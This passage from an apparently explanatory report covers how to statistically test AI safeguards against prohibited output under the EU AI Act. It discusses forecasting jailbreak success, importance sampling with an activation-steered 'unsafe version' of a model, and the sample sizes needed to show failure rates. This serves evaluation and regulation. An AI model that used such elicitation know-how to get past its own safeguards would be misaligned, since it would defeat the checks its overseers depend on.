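In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the chance that the model would write one specific sentence, without waiting for it to do so. They could do this because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. But this method understates the danger because it doesn't count the same information in a different word order.

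A smaller and more realistic experiment collected at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a revealing keyword anywhere in the answer. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the best query would succeed in more than half of attempts. That is useful for deciding where to look next, but one wrong answer in four is too many for a release decision based on the forecast alone.

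The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source and that users do not adapt after a refusal. It cannot predict a new kind of jailbreak. It also needs some elicitation probabilities above zero, which is a problem for image generators. They don't usually provide a probability that the next picture will be prohibited, so an evaluator has to generate many pictures for each request and count the prohibited ones. If no request produces a prohibited picture, the evaluator has no line to fit and has to use the rule of three instead.

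Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate a very small elicitation probability for a single query. They adjust the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then collect answers from that version. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

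weight of an answer = its probability in the original model / its probability in the unsafe version

The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, an evaluator who took 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing nothing harmful, and if so could conclude only that the rate is below 0.6%.

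The estimate will be too low if the original model can give harmful answers of a kind that the unsafe version almost never gives. The two methods could work together, since Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a more efficient way to measure the probabilities they extrapolate from.

### Why one failure proves more than many refusals

A tester who obtains a prohibited picture and can show that the system made it has proved that the system can generate such pictures, even if the system refuses every later request.

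Refusals alone cannot prove that a system is unable to generate something, since a later attempt may succeed, but a provider can sometimes argue this from the product's design. An editor that can only crop photographs and change their brightness cannot invent a nude body, and a provider can establish this without large-scale testing. For a generator that can draw realistic people, a provider can show at most that failures are rarer than some rate under stated conditions.

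A single success has to be well documented to count as proof. The tester should keep the request, any uploaded photograph and the output, and record the time and account settings. Otherwise the provider can object that the output came from another tool, or that the uploaded photograph was already nude. Having a second person repeat the test helps answer both objections.

One success also shows very little about frequency. If a tester gets one prohibited picture in 3,000 attempts, the true rate could be from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540 at 95% confidence. The rate matters in law because capability alone does not trigger the EU ban, as the law firm William Fry explains in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). One picture disproves a claim that the safeguards never fail, but settling a dispute about whether they are adequate usually requires a rate.

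### Putting numbers on "reproducible" and "reliably prevent"

The European Union set no number for either phrase in Article 5 or recital 12. The recital refers to reducing the likelihood of prohibited material "in each specific case", which suggests lawmakers did not want one pass mark for every product. A regulator or provider still needs working figures to plan a test, and choosing them means judging how much harm is tolerable.

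One way to define "reproducible" is by what an ordinary user could achieve in an evening. If a user can make 100 attempts in that time, an outcome might count as reproducible when the user has at least an even chance of producing it, which requires a success rate of about 0.7% per attempt. A tester who got 15 prohibited pictures in 1,000 independent attempts could say with 95% confidence that the rate is above 0.9%, so the outcome would meet the definition. A stricter regulator might set the threshold at a 10% chance in 100 attempts, or about 0.1% per attempt.

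"Reliably prevent" could mean a limit on the number of forbidden pictures that get through. With the 100,000 forbidden attempts a month imagined earlier, a provider would need 30,000 clean test attempts to show that at most ten such pictures get through each month, and 300,000 to show that at most one does. If the safeguards let harmless pictures through instead of blocking the requests, a reviewer has to check those pictures. At five seconds each, 300,000 pictures take more than 400 hours, which a small provider could hardly afford for every update.

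Demanding a completely clean test can also be unfair. A provider whose system fails once in 3,000 attempts is three times better than a limit of 1 in 1,000, yet it has a 63% chance of at least one failure in a 3,000-attempt test. A larger test can allow some failures and still enforce the same limit:

| Failures allowed | Attempts needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a system failing once in 3,000 attempts passes |
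|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 37% |
| 10 | About 17,000 | 97% |

The provider must set the number of attempts and allowed failures beforehand. If it keeps testing until it gets 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure, even a system that fails once in 1,000 attempts will eventually pass. The provider should also fix every failure it finds, including those within the allowance, because recital 12 calls for corrective measures when someone gets around a safeguard. After a substantial fix, it has to start the count again.

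### What testers can conclude with different access

Independent testers often have to work with whatever access the provider gives them. The table compares what they can conclude at three levels.

| Access | What testers can do | What a success shows | What a clean test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public app or website | Usually a few hundred attempts by hand | The product can produce the material for its users | A loose limit on failures in that product |
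| API | Tens of thousands of automated attempts, sometimes with word probabilities | The system behind the API can produce the material | A much tighter limit, but only for the API |
| Weights | Unlimited attempts on a fixed copy, changes to activations, retraining | The model can produce the material, with whatever changes the testers made | Stronger evidence that the capability is absent, if tampering fails too |

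A tester with public access who makes 300 attempts without a failure can conclude that the failure rate for similar requests is probably below 1%. If a free account allows 100 attempts a day, showing that the rate is probably below 0.1% would take a month, and the provider may change the product in that time. Using more accounts would be faster, but the provider's terms may forbid it. Public access is therefore much better suited to finding failures, as Offlimits did in the Dutch case, than to showing that they are rare.

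API access makes it much easier to run large numbers of attempts. A program can make 30,000 in a day or two if the provider allows it, which lowers the upper limit to 1 in 10,000. If the API also returns the probabilities of possible words, testers of language models can use the forecasting method even when every answer is a refusal. But the tighter limit doesn't apply to an app with different filters.

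Testers who have the weights can make enough attempts to measure rare failures directly, use importance sampling on a language model, and retrain the model to check whether a capability is only hidden. They also know that the model doesn't change during testing. Users of an open-weight model have the same file, so the results apply directly to what they can do. For a hosted product, testers can use the weights to learn how much the safeguards have to prevent, but they need the app or API to measure how often those safeguards fail.
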